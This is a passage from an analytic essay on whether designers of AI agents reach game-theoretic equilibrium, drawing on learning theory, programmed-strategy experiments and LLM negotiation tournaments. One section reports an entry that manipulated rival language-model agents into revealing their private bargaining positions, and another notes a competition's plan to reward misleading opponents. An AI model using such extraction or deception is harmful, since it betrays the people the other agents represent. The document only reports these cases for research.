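In a correlated equilibrium, a designer still wants to follow the mediator after hearing its recommendation. Here, the designer only has to prefer following the mediator to committing to one fixed design beforehand. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, note that the two concepts coincide when each player has at most two choices. In the message-format example, the 51% limit on clashes under correlated equilibrium therefore also holds for no-regret designers in the long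 run. That rules out the endless clash, but it doesn't determine which format they will use or guarantee that they will settle on one.

When designers have more choices, coarse correlated equilibrium can allow far more outcomes. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game about the quality of a service, elimination leads both designers to zero quality and a payoff of 2. If the two designers instead always choose the same quality and use each level from 0 to 7 equally often, they average 5.5 each. A designer that committed to one level while its rival continued to use all eight would average at most 4.5, so neither has any regret. This distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium with an average quality of 3.5, although zero quality is the only rationalizable outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan state that the Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium whenever elimination leaves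 a single outcome, but this game is a counterexample. Their statement holds when every designer has a dominant choice, as in the bargaining-tool example.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described a more demanding rule, regret matching, in 2000. For each alternative design, a designer calculates how much more it would have earned by using that design every time it used its current one. It then switches to the alternative with a probability proportional to the gain. If all designers do this, the frequencies with which they use each combination of designs approach the set of correlated equilibria. In Maskin's three-by-three game, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so these frequencies approach the Nash equilibrium.

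These results are about long-run frequencies. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, object that averages reveal little about how a system behaves. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), a longer version of the impossibility paper, lists results in which the averages behave well while day-to-day play cycles or is formally chaotic. A forecaster can't predict what a firm will deploy next month from an average that may take years to settle.

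### Learning to predict a rational rival

The rules so far are fairly mechanical. A more sophisticated designer would try to forecast how its rival will respond to events. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' plans for the whole repeated game, revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes its expected payoff. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the plans the players actually follow, their forecasts become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The beliefs are compatible if each player gives the others' true plans a positive probability, however small, which game theorists call a grain of truth.

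Suppose Designer 1 is 99% sure that its rival picks a format by tossing a coin each round, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival always uses the structured format. If the rival does always use structure, Designer 1 switches to structure after five rounds, and after ten it is 91% sure that the rival always uses it. If Designer 1 had started at 0% instead of 1%, it would have stayed at 0% however many rounds it saw.

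Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that a grain of truth is hard to get. In many games, including Battle of the Sexes, players can't get one just by being cautious, which here means giving some probability to every plan in a broad set chosen without regard to payoffs, such as all plans up to a certain complexity. For any definite plan for Designer 1, there is an equally simple plan for Designer 2 that clashes with it every time. If Designer 1 could learn to predict that plan, it would abandon its own. It can therefore think its own plan is best only if it practically rules out the clashing plan, which a cautious designer wouldn't do. To follow a plan it thinks is best, each designer needs a more complicated one, which its rival was certain it would not follow.

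The twelve clashing rounds fit this argument well. Suppose each designer is certain that the other uses free language with some fixed but unknown probability, and has almost no initial opinion about what that probability is. It is then rational for each to choose the best response to the other's record so far, which is fictitious play. But both designers' choices actually follow this exact rule, so each has ruled out the truth about its rival and keeps treating the rival's choices as random.

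Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar requires players to be able to learn too much. Rational designers only need to be able to learn the behavior that rational play produces. That excludes a plan to clash with the rival every time, because clashing would also hurt the designer who did it. Norman shows that such learning is possible in many coordination games. In his main example, players know a limit on how many past rounds the others' plans can depend on, and they randomize until they match. His result shows that rational designers can learn to match formats, but not that they will have the beliefs they need to do so.

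The problem is more serious in games like matching pennies. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2001) replaces the coins' money prizes with ice cream, milk shakes, cola and chips, so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values winning or losing. A rational player randomizes only if its two options have exactly equal expected value. Whatever a player forecasts from past play, the chance that its tastes make the two options exactly equal is zero, so each player makes a definite choice. But if both players could forecast those choices, the loser would switch, so at least one of them must be forecasting badly.

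Foster and Young prove that this happens a positive fraction of the time under any learning rule, even if the players plan far ahead. An observer might still see average play approach the equilibrium. Designers of fraud detectors and designers of agents that try to evade them may be in such a game, and each is probably unsure of the other's payoffs.

Researchers have since constructed beliefs that do contain a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines a class of strategies so broad that it includes the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. It describes the solution as "purely theoretical", though it shows that computable approximations exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) finds strategies that a program can approximate ever more closely and that approach equilibrium even when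 players don't know the game. These results don't settle which equilibrium the players approach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such learners might end up always defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, depending on their priors and on chance.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, reasoning language-model agents come to play as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, without special training. This result concerns agents that meet many times after deployment, whereas their designers are playing a different and much slower game.

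### Where learning reaches Nash equilibrium

Game theorists have proved convergence for several kinds of game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists many of the results.

| Kind of game | What defines it | What reaches Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | One player's gain is the other's loss | Average play under fictitious play or no-regret learning; play itself under some newer methods |
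| Potential | One number rises whenever a single player improves its own payoff | Best replies, one player at a time |
| Supermodular | When one player raises its choice, the others have more reason to raise theirs | Best replies, starting from the lowest or highest choices |
| Weakly acyclic | From any start, some series of single best replies ends at an equilibrium of definite choices | Best replies with random timing |
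| Quantity competition with linear prices and costs | Firms choose output, as in Bernheim's example | Average play under no-regret learning |

The message-format example is a potential game, with a score of 7 for either match, 2 for the clash in which both designers insist, and 0 for the clash in which both give way. When one designer changes format alone, the score changes by exactly as much as that designer's payoff. This guarantees that designers who take turns will reach a match, but it doesn't determine which one.

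*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives the learning defense some further support. It reports that best replies with random timing, a rule the economist Peyton Young analyzed in 2004, reach equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. It also shows that almost every game without ties is weakly acyclic if it has many players, few choices each and at least one equilibrium of definite choices. But no simple rule of this kind reaches equilibrium in every game that has such an equilibrium.

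In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell published a more discouraging theorem about uncoupled rules, in which each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs but not on anyone else's. As Milionis and colleagues report, such rules can fail to reach Nash equilibrium even in games with only one equilibrium. Designers who don't know what their rivals pay for computing have to use uncoupled rules. Some uncoupled rules that include randomness do reach an approximate equilibrium, but they can take extremely long, and jumping at random among all possible mixed strategies would also reach one eventually.

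Milionis and colleagues went further and allowed the rule to use everyone's payoffs. Their theorem covers any deterministic rule that changes the players' mixed strategies continuously and stops changing them at an equilibrium. They found a game with two players and three choices each in which no such rule converges to the equilibria from every starting point. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that steadily drew every starting point toward the loop would have to shrink the whole space of strategies, which has no hole, onto a shape that has one, and no continuous rule can do that.

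This theorem applies only to rules without randomness, and it requires a measure of progress that falls everywhere outside the equilibria and is constant along the loop. The game is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact numerical coincidences that almost no games have. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a simple rule that works, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria in a set of games that doesn't depend on such coincidences, but only for rules that stop at every approximate equilibrium.

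The rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium assumes that somebody has already found one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) think that the difficulty of finding one is the real obstacle. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, they conjecture that no rule whose steps are all easy to compute can reach equilibrium in every game, unless a Nash equilibrium is itself easy to compute, which most computer scientists doubt. They prove this for the rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium and have a similar result for a second family of rules, but they have not proved the general conjecture.

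These theorems do not directly undermine the prediction in the bargaining-tool example, where almost any sensible adjustment rule leads to the equilibrium. They do show that players do not always reach an equilibrium eventually, so anyone who relies on convergence has to specify which kind of game the designers are playing and how they adjust.

### Predicting the path instead of the endpoint

If learning doesn't always lead to equilibrium, one could instead predict where it does lead. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes predicting, for any learning rule, the set of states to which the rule keeps returning, allowing for arbitrarily small errors along the way. This set may contain cycles as well as equilibria.

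*Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version called a sink equilibrium. This is a group of combinations that players never leave once they enter it, if they make best replies one at a time. Maskin's game has two sink equilibria, the Nash equilibrium in the middle and the group of four corners. The cycle of best replies that makes the corners rationalizable could keep designers moving among them forever. But a designer who looked at their regret would notice that the middle option would have earned more, and would leave the corners.

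Omidshafiei and colleagues developed α-Rank to rank AI agents, including versions of the Go program AlphaGo. It starts with a population of $m$ players for each role, all using the same design. Occasionally one player tries a new design, and the others compare payoffs and tend to copy the better one. If the new design's advantage is $d$, it takes over the population with probability

$$\frac{1-e^{-\alpha d}}{1-e^{-m\alpha d}},$$

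where $\alpha$ measures how strongly players favor better designs. New designs are so rare that each takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The populations therefore move from one combination of designs to another, and α-Rank scores each combination by the share of time they spend there in the long run. This gives a single answer for every game, and computing it is much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium.

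In Battle of the Sexes, Omidshafiei and colleagues found that the populations spend half their time in each of the two matching outcomes. The same is true of the message-format example, but only over a very long run. With their settings (a population of 50 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1), the populations would switch from one format to the other only about once in 400 billion attempts at a new design. Forecasting a real market would therefore require knowing which format it started with, information that α-Rank does not use.

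The result also depends on $\alpha$. In the bargaining-tool example, the same settings put the populations in the Nash outcome only about 56% of the time, because the price tool's advantage of 0.05 is too small for copying to favor it strongly. This is nearly the same as the quantal response prediction at precision 5. A larger $\alpha$ would bring the figure close to 100%. To forecast designers' choices, an analyst would have to estimate $\alpha$, like precision, from their behavior.

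Yan and colleagues object that α-Rank lets players move to any better design, whereas a designer training an agent usually looks for the best one. The number of combinations can also be a problem, since ten designers with thirteen models each have about 138 billion, all of which need payoff estimates. Both methods are useful for ranking agents from a fixed list. When used to predict what designers will deploy, they replace the assumption of equilibrium with an assumption about how designers learn, for which the evidence is still limited.

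### How much practice designers get

Designers revise their agents much less often than the agents act. Multiplicative weights comes with a guarantee: if a designer sets the learning rate well, its average regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$w\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}},$$

where $n$ is the number of designs and $w$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff. In the bargaining-tool example, Designer 2 has four designs, and its payoffs range from 2.24 to 5.04. To guarantee regret below 0.05, the advantage of the price tool, it needs about 2,200 rounds. That would take 180 years if it revised its agent once a month. Learning could be much faster against a rival that never changes, but until average regret falls below 0.05, a designer could leave out the tool every time and still meet the guarantee.

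The theorem about rational learning also assumes that the game never ends. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that if the game lasts a large but finite number of rounds, Kalai and Lehrer's condition no longer implies even approximate Nash play.

Designers also see little of what their rivals deploy. Best-reply dynamics and fictitious play require a record of the rival's designs, but a firm may know only that its agent closed fewer deals this month. Some no-regret rules need only the designer's own payoffs, but they take longer because the designer learns how well a design does only by deploying it.

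New models make old experience misleading. Suppose both designers have used the structured format for twelve months, and Designer 2 moves permanently to a new model that handles only free language. If Designer 1 follows fictitious play, the old record outweighs the new one for nine months, and the formats clash throughout. A designer that looked only at the last release would adapt after a single clash. But when both designers can adapt, such a short memory keeps them switching formats at the same time, so the formats still clash. No length of memory is best in both situations, and a designer may not know which one it is in.

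Imitation could make up for some of this. If a thousand similar firms each try something different, they produce as much experience in a month as one firm would in eighty years. This is the strongest case for the learning defense, and it comes closest to what Nash had in mind. But imitation works only if firms can see which designs succeeded. They can often find out which model a successful competitor uses, but not its prompts and tools.

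The defense is also more plausible for the deployed agents themselves. A bidding agent may take part in thousands of auctions a day, under rules that stay the same for months. Even there, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends coarse correlated equilibrium as the target for an agent in a repeated advertising auction, and suggests checking how much the agent would have gained by using the best fixed alternative. Low regret for the agent doesn't mean that its designer chose well, because regret is calculated with the rivals' past behavior held fixed. Kolumbus and Nisan show that a user can sometimes gain by misreporting its payoffs to its agent, because this changes how the other agents learn to behave.

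### Practice in simulation

A supporter of the learning defense can answer that designers no longer have to learn in the market. A firm can simulate 2,200 rounds of negotiation overnight and repeat them whenever a supplier releases a new model, which makes slow feedback much less of a problem. If each designer has a dominant choice, as in the bargaining-tool example, accurate simulations should lead both to the equilibrium before either deploys anything.

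Simulation is less helpful in the message-format example. Suppose each designer simulates two populations that learn by imitation. Designer 1 assumes that 60% of the firms in each role start with free language, and its simulation ends with everybody using it. Designer 2 assumes 40%, and its simulation ends with everybody using the structured format. Each designer has found a real equilibrium and has no regret in its own simulation, but they deploy different formats and lose 2. More rounds wouldn't help, because both simulations have already converged. A shared public simulator with the same starting point would prevent the mismatch, but it would be acting as a public signal, like the platform's coin.

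Each designer must also choose which rivals to simulate. If Designer 1 has never thought of the price tool, its simulated rivals won't have one, and practice will only make it more confident in its overestimate of what a cheap agent will earn. In Kalai and Lehrer's terms, its beliefs lack a grain of truth, and simulated experience can't correct them.

Training agents in a good simulation can produce some designs that nobody listed. Yan and colleagues describe methods that repeatedly train a new agent to beat a mixture of the existing ones, then add the new agent to the list. Such an agent might invent a bluff or a way of wording threats that surprises its designer. But it can only use what the simulation contains, so if the simulated world has no market prices to look up, training will not produce an agent that looks them up.

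If the rival sells access to its agent, a firm could fill some of these gaps by testing against the actual agent. Otherwise, the firm can update its simulation after each unexpected market result, but this brings back the slow feedback that simulation was meant to avoid.

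## What people do when they program strategies

Long before anyone deployed AI agents, economists ran experiments in which people did much the same job as the agents' designers do now. Each participant writes a complete plan for a game, and the plan then plays in their place. Reinhard Selten proposed this approach in 1967 and called it the strategy method. Participants can't step in once play begins, so they have to decide in advance how to treat rivals whose plans they haven't seen.

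Dal Bó and Fréchette (2010), in *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, asked people to design strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that this had a negligible effect on their behavior. A large effect would have made experiments with ordinary players a poor guide to designers. The strategies included tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

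Programming made more difference in experiments with a collective-risk game, in which group members pay into a fund and risk losing the money they kept if the fund misses its target. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people who delegated their play to a program kept aiming for the target even when they could revise the program. A bad first round also seemed to affect them less than it affected people who played for themselves. The program worked as a commitment because its owner couldn't react to the others on impulse. Most participants would still have preferred to play for themselves, perhaps because some earned much more than others. If this carries over to firms, a designer will respond less to provocation than someone who bargains in person.

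### Half a million random games

The experiment most favorable to Nash equilibrium used ordinary payoff tables. Selten, Abbink and colleagues (2000), in *How to Play 3x3-Games*, asked 36 economics students to write a method for playing any game with two players and three choices each. The payoffs were random whole numbers from 0 to 99. The students worked for a semester in two separate groups of 18. They first played such games against each other, then drew flow charts of their strategies, which one of the researchers programmed.

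In each of the five tournaments, every program played every other program in its group in the same 500,000 games, once in each role. Each program's only input was the current table, and it had no memory, so it couldn't reward or punish a rival for earlier choices.

Between tournaments, the students got better feedback than most designers could expect. Each student could review 1,000 of the games, sorted from worst result to best, and see what everyone on the other side had chosen. Half of the grade depended on the program's best-reply ratio in the last tournament, which is the payoff it earned divided by the most it could have earned against the same rivals. Students therefore had a strong reason to forecast each other's choices and no reason to try to finish ahead of each other.

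About 80% of the games had at least one pure equilibrium, in which both players make a definite choice. The programs reached a pure equilibrium 51% of the time in the first tournament and 74% in the last. These seem to be percentages of all the games, although Selten and colleagues describe them as percentages of the games that have a pure equilibrium, which doesn't fit their more detailed results. If so, the programs reached a pure equilibrium in about 64% of the games that had one at first, and in about 93% by the last tournament.

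In games with exactly one pure equilibrium, the programs reached it 98% of the time by the last tournament. They had started at about 63% in one group and 75% in the other.

Repeated elimination of dominated choices explains only part of this. It leads to the equilibrium in about 73% of the games that have exactly one, so to reach 98%, the programs must also have played the equilibrium in at least nine tenths of the others. Dominance played almost no role in the advanced programs. Most of them looked for an equilibrium directly, and over time they became more likely to choose a weakly dominated option when it was the only one that belonged to an equilibrium. The students seem to have learned a rule, "find the equilibrium cell", that worked because the other students were learning it too.

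The rule didn't make the students as well off as they could have been. Their programs averaged 70.8 points per game in the last tournament, and would have averaged 79.3 if every program had aimed for the cell with the highest joint payoff. But each student would then have gained by departing from that plan, just as each designer in the bargaining-tool example gains by switching to a cheaper model.

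The average best-reply ratio rose from 92.1% to 97.2%, so by the end a typical program earned almost as much as it could have. The direct count of equilibrium choices is much better evidence that the students had converged, because programs that all aimed for the highest joint payoff would have had a ratio of 95%, even though they often wouldn't have been in equilibrium.

### Several equilibria, or none

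When a game had several pure equilibria, the programs tended to settle on the one with the highest joint payoff. One group's programs did this strongly in the last two tournaments, and the other's only in the last. The groups had no contact, so they found this rule independently.

That rule wouldn't help in the message-format example, because both matching cells total 8. Designers might also find it less attractive than the students did. Every student's program played every game from both sides, so an equilibrium that favored one player helped each student as often as it hurt. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the result, and that the result could differ without it. A designer who always has the weaker model would have less reason to accept the equilibrium with the highest total.

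About a fifth of the games had no pure equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in these, but none of the students programmed their agents to look for it. Most used some version of three simpler rules, which correspond to levels 1 to 3 in a level-k model whose level-0 players choose at random. The first rule picks the option with the best average payoff, the second picks the best response to the first, and the third picks the best response to the second.

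Selten and colleagues calculated how well each rule would do against the others in these games. Each number is the average payoff of the program on the left.

| | Against one step | Against two steps | Against three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step** | 62 | 45 | 57 |
| **Two steps** | 76 | 56 | 36 |
| **Three steps** | 52 | 72 | 50 |

The two-step rule beats the one-step rule, and the three-step rule beats the two-step rule, but the one-step rule is the best of these replies to a three-step rival. The rules therefore form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, which may be why nobody went on to a fourth step. A designer can easily think too many steps ahead of its rivals.

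If the students had been limited to these three rules, the mixed equilibrium would have been to use one step 38% of the time, two steps 24% and three steps 38%, for an average of 56.0 points. The programs averaged 58.0 in the last tournament, which Selten and colleagues take as a sign that the restricted game has some predictive power. But programs that used each rule a third of the time would have averaged 56.2, so it is hard to tell equilibrium from many other mixtures by the average payoff. Selten and colleagues call it "no more than a vague speculation" that play would approach the mixed equilibrium after many more tournaments.

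The best program in one group played the best reply to a rival who would make the two-step choice with probability 12/17 and each of the other choices with probability 2.5/17. Each student had 17 rivals, so the student who wrote the program may have estimated that 12 of them would think two steps ahead. The program earned 97% of the highest possible payoff in these games. The feedback had allowed the student to forecast the rivals' choices well enough that an equilibrium wasn't needed.

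Selten and colleagues warn that they have only two independent observations, because the students in each group influenced one another for months. Equilibrium play rose steadily enough in both groups to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the researchers can't claim the same for the preference for high joint payoffs. The participants were also third- and fourth-year economics students, who had probably come across Nash equilibrium and would expect their classmates to know it.

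### Fair targets in a repeated market

People programmed quite differently in an earlier study, *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players* (Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich, 1997). The 23 participants in a student seminar each managed one of two unequal firms that chose how much to produce in each of 20 periods. They played the game themselves in three rounds and then wrote programs for three rounds of computer tournaments.

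Game theory usually predicts, by reasoning backward, that both firms will produce the single-period equilibrium output in every period. In period 20, neither firm can reward or punish the other later, so both produce that output. Both can foresee this in period 19, so they have no reason to restrict output then either, and so on back to period 1. Nash equilibrium alone is slightly more permissive, because it allows threats that a firm wouldn't want to carry out.

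The participants typically began with an "ideal point", a cooperative target for both firms that they considered fair. Their programs then followed a "measure for measure policy": if the rival moved toward or away from the ideal point, the program made a similar move. The participants didn't form numerical expectations of what the rival would do or optimize anything. More typical programs tended to do better.

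A simple calculation shows why such a program can do well. Suppose two equal firms face the linear price in Bernheim's example, in units where each earns 100 per period if they share the monopoly output. In the one-period equilibrium, each earns about 89. A firm that cheats while the other produces half the monopoly output earns 112.5 that period. Suppose the rival produces half the monopoly output until someone cheats, then produces the equilibrium output for the rest of the 20-period game. The best reply is to cooperate for 19 periods and cheat in the last, which earns 2,012.5 in total. A firm that never cheats earns 2,000, over 99% as much. If both firms produced the equilibrium output in every period, each would earn only about 1,778.

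In the agent design game, each designer chooses a whole program. Two programs like these are therefore not quite in equilibrium, but neither designer could gain even 1% by replacing its own. An observer who used backward reasoning would get the price and output wrong in every period. Observed behavior can therefore be far from equilibrium even when designers have little incentive to switch programs.

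The difference between the two studies comes partly from the games. Reciprocity was impossible in the random games, where programs had no memory, but possible in the duopoly, where the same firms met 20 times. The random games also required a rule that would work for any payoff table, such as looking for an equilibrium, while the duopolists could think at length about what was fair in one particular market. The students who played random games also had their grades tied to the best-reply ratio, and their feedback showed them exactly where they had failed to make a best reply. This very likely taught them to look for best replies.

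In both studies, though, people looked for an outcome that others would also recognize as sensible, whether that was the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or a fair division of the market. A firm whose agent haggles once with a stranger is more like the students with the random games. If the agent instead renews a supply contract with the same partner every month, the firm should expect more of the reciprocity that appeared in the duopoly.

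### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod's tournaments had already made reciprocity famous. He invited experts to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched every program with every other. His first tournament had 14 entries and games of 200 rounds. Since the players knew which round would be the last, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. Yet tit for tat won, and the other leading programs were also what Axelrod called "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect.

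Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries. This time the length of the games was uncertain, so cooperation could be part of an equilibrium. Tit for tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first tournament.

The second tournament also showed how hard it is to choose a program based on how it would have done against past rivals. Axelrod had worked out that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When someone submitted it to the second, it finished 24th. The new entries included some that took advantage of its tolerance for single defections.

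### A competition for negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) followed Axelrod's format with agents built on a language model. The 278 participants wrote prompts that told an agent how to negotiate. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, so differences between them came from the prompts. About 31% of the participants said they had considerable or extensive negotiating experience.

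Participants could first practice by having their own agents haggle with one another over a used lamp. In a preliminary tournament, 254 of them submitted an agent without knowing that it would negotiate the price of a used table. They then learned how well their agents had done compared with the others. They had five days to revise their prompts, using a second practice exercise about a rental contract with several terms.

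In the final round, 197 agents negotiated with each other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Every pair met in both roles. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations in total. The researchers judged each agent by the value it claimed for itself, the total value it created with its counterpart, the impression it made on that counterpart, and how few messages it needed. Agents that failed to agree got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the contract negotiations.

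The creator of the winning agent, NegoMate, instructed it to reason step by step before making an offer. It had to work out its goals, how much each item mattered, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted, and keep this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points of any agent in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and left the second-best impression on its counterparts. Many current models reason before answering without being told to, so the same prompt might give a smaller advantage today.

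Another entry was among the best at claiming value because it exploited a weakness in rival agents to make them reveal their private bargaining positions. Its counterparts were unhappy with the result, and it ranked in the bottom 12th percentile for the impression it left, which kept it from doing better overall. This was a case of unawareness for any entrant who hadn't thought of such an attack. A payoff table drawn up beforehand from ordinary bargaining styles would have left out one of the strongest designs.

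The attack also shows why results from one tournament may not last. Once designers know about it, they can add defenses, and if most do, the attack is no longer worth using. If they then drop the defenses, it becomes worth using again. There may be an equilibrium in which some designers attack and some defend, but it would depend on how much designers give up by defending, and the competition provides no figure for that.

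### Toughness and the wrong lesson

Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often. This helped them earn more points in the contract negotiations, although they claimed less than other agents when they made a deal. Dominant agents, which pressed their own interests firmly, claimed more in the deals they made. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign these styles at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

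Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says one reason was the idea that a robot would be endlessly patient. Ruthlessness is a sensible best reply to a rival that never walks away. It resembles level-1 reasoning, because it treats the rival as a machine with no strategy of its own. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was instructed that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it had trouble claiming value.

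Feedback didn't correct this. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the two prompts from each of 157 people who entered both rounds. On average, the final prompts were less warm and more dominant. A learning model in which successful styles spread seems to predict the opposite.

The entrants may have learned a reasonable lesson from a game that was unlike most of the final round. Their tournament feedback came from haggling over the price of a table, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Warmth helped an agent's own score in the contract negotiations, which made up two thirds of the final round. The organizers had warned that the final would be more complex, but the entrants had no tournament results from that kind of negotiation. Designers face the same problem whenever they move a successful agent from one market to another.

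### Were the entrants in equilibrium?

Vaccaro and colleagues used the competition to study which kinds of prompt go with good results, not to test Nash equilibrium. They didn't calculate the best reply to the other entries.

Their results still allow a rough check for equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by copying somebody else's design. Agents' average scores ranged from 1,378 to 2,460 points in the rental negotiation and from 1,258 to 1,882 in the job negotiation. The people whose agents scored lowest would almost certainly have earned more points by submitting the leader's prompt, so if points were all that mattered, the entrants were far from equilibrium.

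However, the judges counted more than points, and some people may have entered to try out an idea. An entrant who cared mainly about leaving a good impression could have been making a best reply even with a low score. Firms would present the same difficulty, since an observer sees their designs and some of their results but seldom knows exactly what they want.

A proper test would use the full records. Because every pair of agents negotiated, one could build a 197-by-197 table of designs for each exercise and search it for equilibria, much as Madmon and Tennenholtz do with thirteen models. The next step would be to check how close the final entries were to an equilibrium and whether the revisions after the preliminary round had moved people closer. The table would cover only the prompts that people submitted, and one small model. It couldn't show what people would have written after five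 rounds of feedback, or what other designs would have beaten all the submitted ones.

Other contests give entrants more chances to revise. The site of the long-running Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, ANAC (2026), listed 190 people and 102 submissions, with repeated tournaments and a public leaderboard. One tournament included 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios, and the tenth-ranked agent scored about 11% below the leader. Entrants can see how they compare and upload a new version, which is close to what the learning defense of equilibrium requires. But a leaderboard shows only how well a design did against the current field, not whether a better reply exists or why the leader is winning.

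The task may also make it harder to learn about rivals. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, designers must build an agent that learns about its opponent while hiding its own preferences, and plans for the 2027 edition include rewards for misleading the opponent. Designers who succeed at this keep others from forming the accurate beliefs that an equilibrium requires.

### Ordinary users and their instructions

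Most people who send an agent to bargain for them won't enter a tournament first. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for agents that negotiated as buyers or sellers, and compared the results with human negotiations in the same setting. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as the humans' did, even though the agents were built on the same technology. Who wrote an agent's instructions affected the outcome as much as shared information or code did, and often more.

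Imas and colleagues attribute some of this to "machine fluency", the skill of getting an agent to pursue what its user wants. The notes for a talk on *Agentic Interactions*, in which people bargained over cars, contrast a prompt that only sets strict price limits with one that explains the strategy and the overall goal. A user with little of this skill may know which design would be best and still fail to produce it. The standard agent design game excludes this error because it lets each designer pick any design on the list.

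*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that fair splits were also common in the experiment. This is compatible with Nash equilibrium but isn't evidence for it, because many other divisions could be equilibria too. Fairness helps people choose among them, as it did for the duopolists.

Instructions mattered much less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the researchers used the answers to set up an agent for each person. The agents then traded without human help. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000. People who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't sell significantly more often or pay significantly less, and they didn't get significantly higher prices once their asking prices were taken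 into account.

Agents got better prices when they used a larger model. Anthropic set up parallel markets in which some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, which probably made skill at writing prompts matter less. Aggressive instructions were also only one kind of instruction, and the market was a friendly one among coworkers. With 69 people, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

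The employees' reactions are a bigger problem for the learning defense. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which isn't much better than chance. They also rated the deals as equally fair. People can't move toward a better design if they don't notice that theirs is worse. They also may not choose the design that earns most. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people used three kinds of AI help in a bargaining game, including a delegate that acted for them without giving them a veto, and they didn't prefer the kind that performed best.

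### Feedback, repetition and knowledge of rivals

The participants in these studies were in very different positions, which partly explains why Nash equilibrium predicted behavior well in one study and badly in others.

| Study | Feedback before the final version | Repeated meetings | What people knew about rivals | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | Four rounds, in detail | None that programs could remember | Their choices in 1,000 games each time | Nash with a pure equilibrium, level-k without one |
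| Duopoly | Three rounds of play and earlier tournaments | 20 periods | Experience of playing and of earlier tournaments | Reciprocity, with no best replies |
| Axelrod's second tournament | Results of the first | Many rounds | The earlier programs and their scores | Reciprocity, which can be an equilibrium |
| Negotiation competition | One tournament, on a simpler task | None | How their own agent ranked | None tested; low scorers could have gained by copying |
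| Project Deal | None | None planned | They were coworkers | None tested |

The random games support the idea that designers can learn quickly. The students needed only five tournaments, whereas the guarantee for multiplicative weights would require thousands of rounds to detect a small advantage. Selten, Abbink and colleagues point out that their students studied the last tournament and worked out why their programs had failed, rather than just repeating whatever had worked. A firm could do the same with a few good reports on its rivals, so counting its releases may underestimate how much it can learn.

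But the students had much better feedback than the entrants in the negotiation competition. The studies also differ in their games, participants and incentives, so the table can't show that feedback caused the difference in results. A cleaner experiment would have people program strategies for the same games with and without access to their rivals' choices.

Level-k models are most useful before players get feedback and in games with no pure equilibrium. Even in the first tournament of random games, though, a model that puts everyone at the same level doesn't fit perfectly. The programs earned about as much as a population of one-step players would have (63.4 points against 63.7), but their best-reply ratio was 92.1%, compared with 85.5% for that population. Some of the students were already predicting their rivals' choices better than they could have with a one-step rule.

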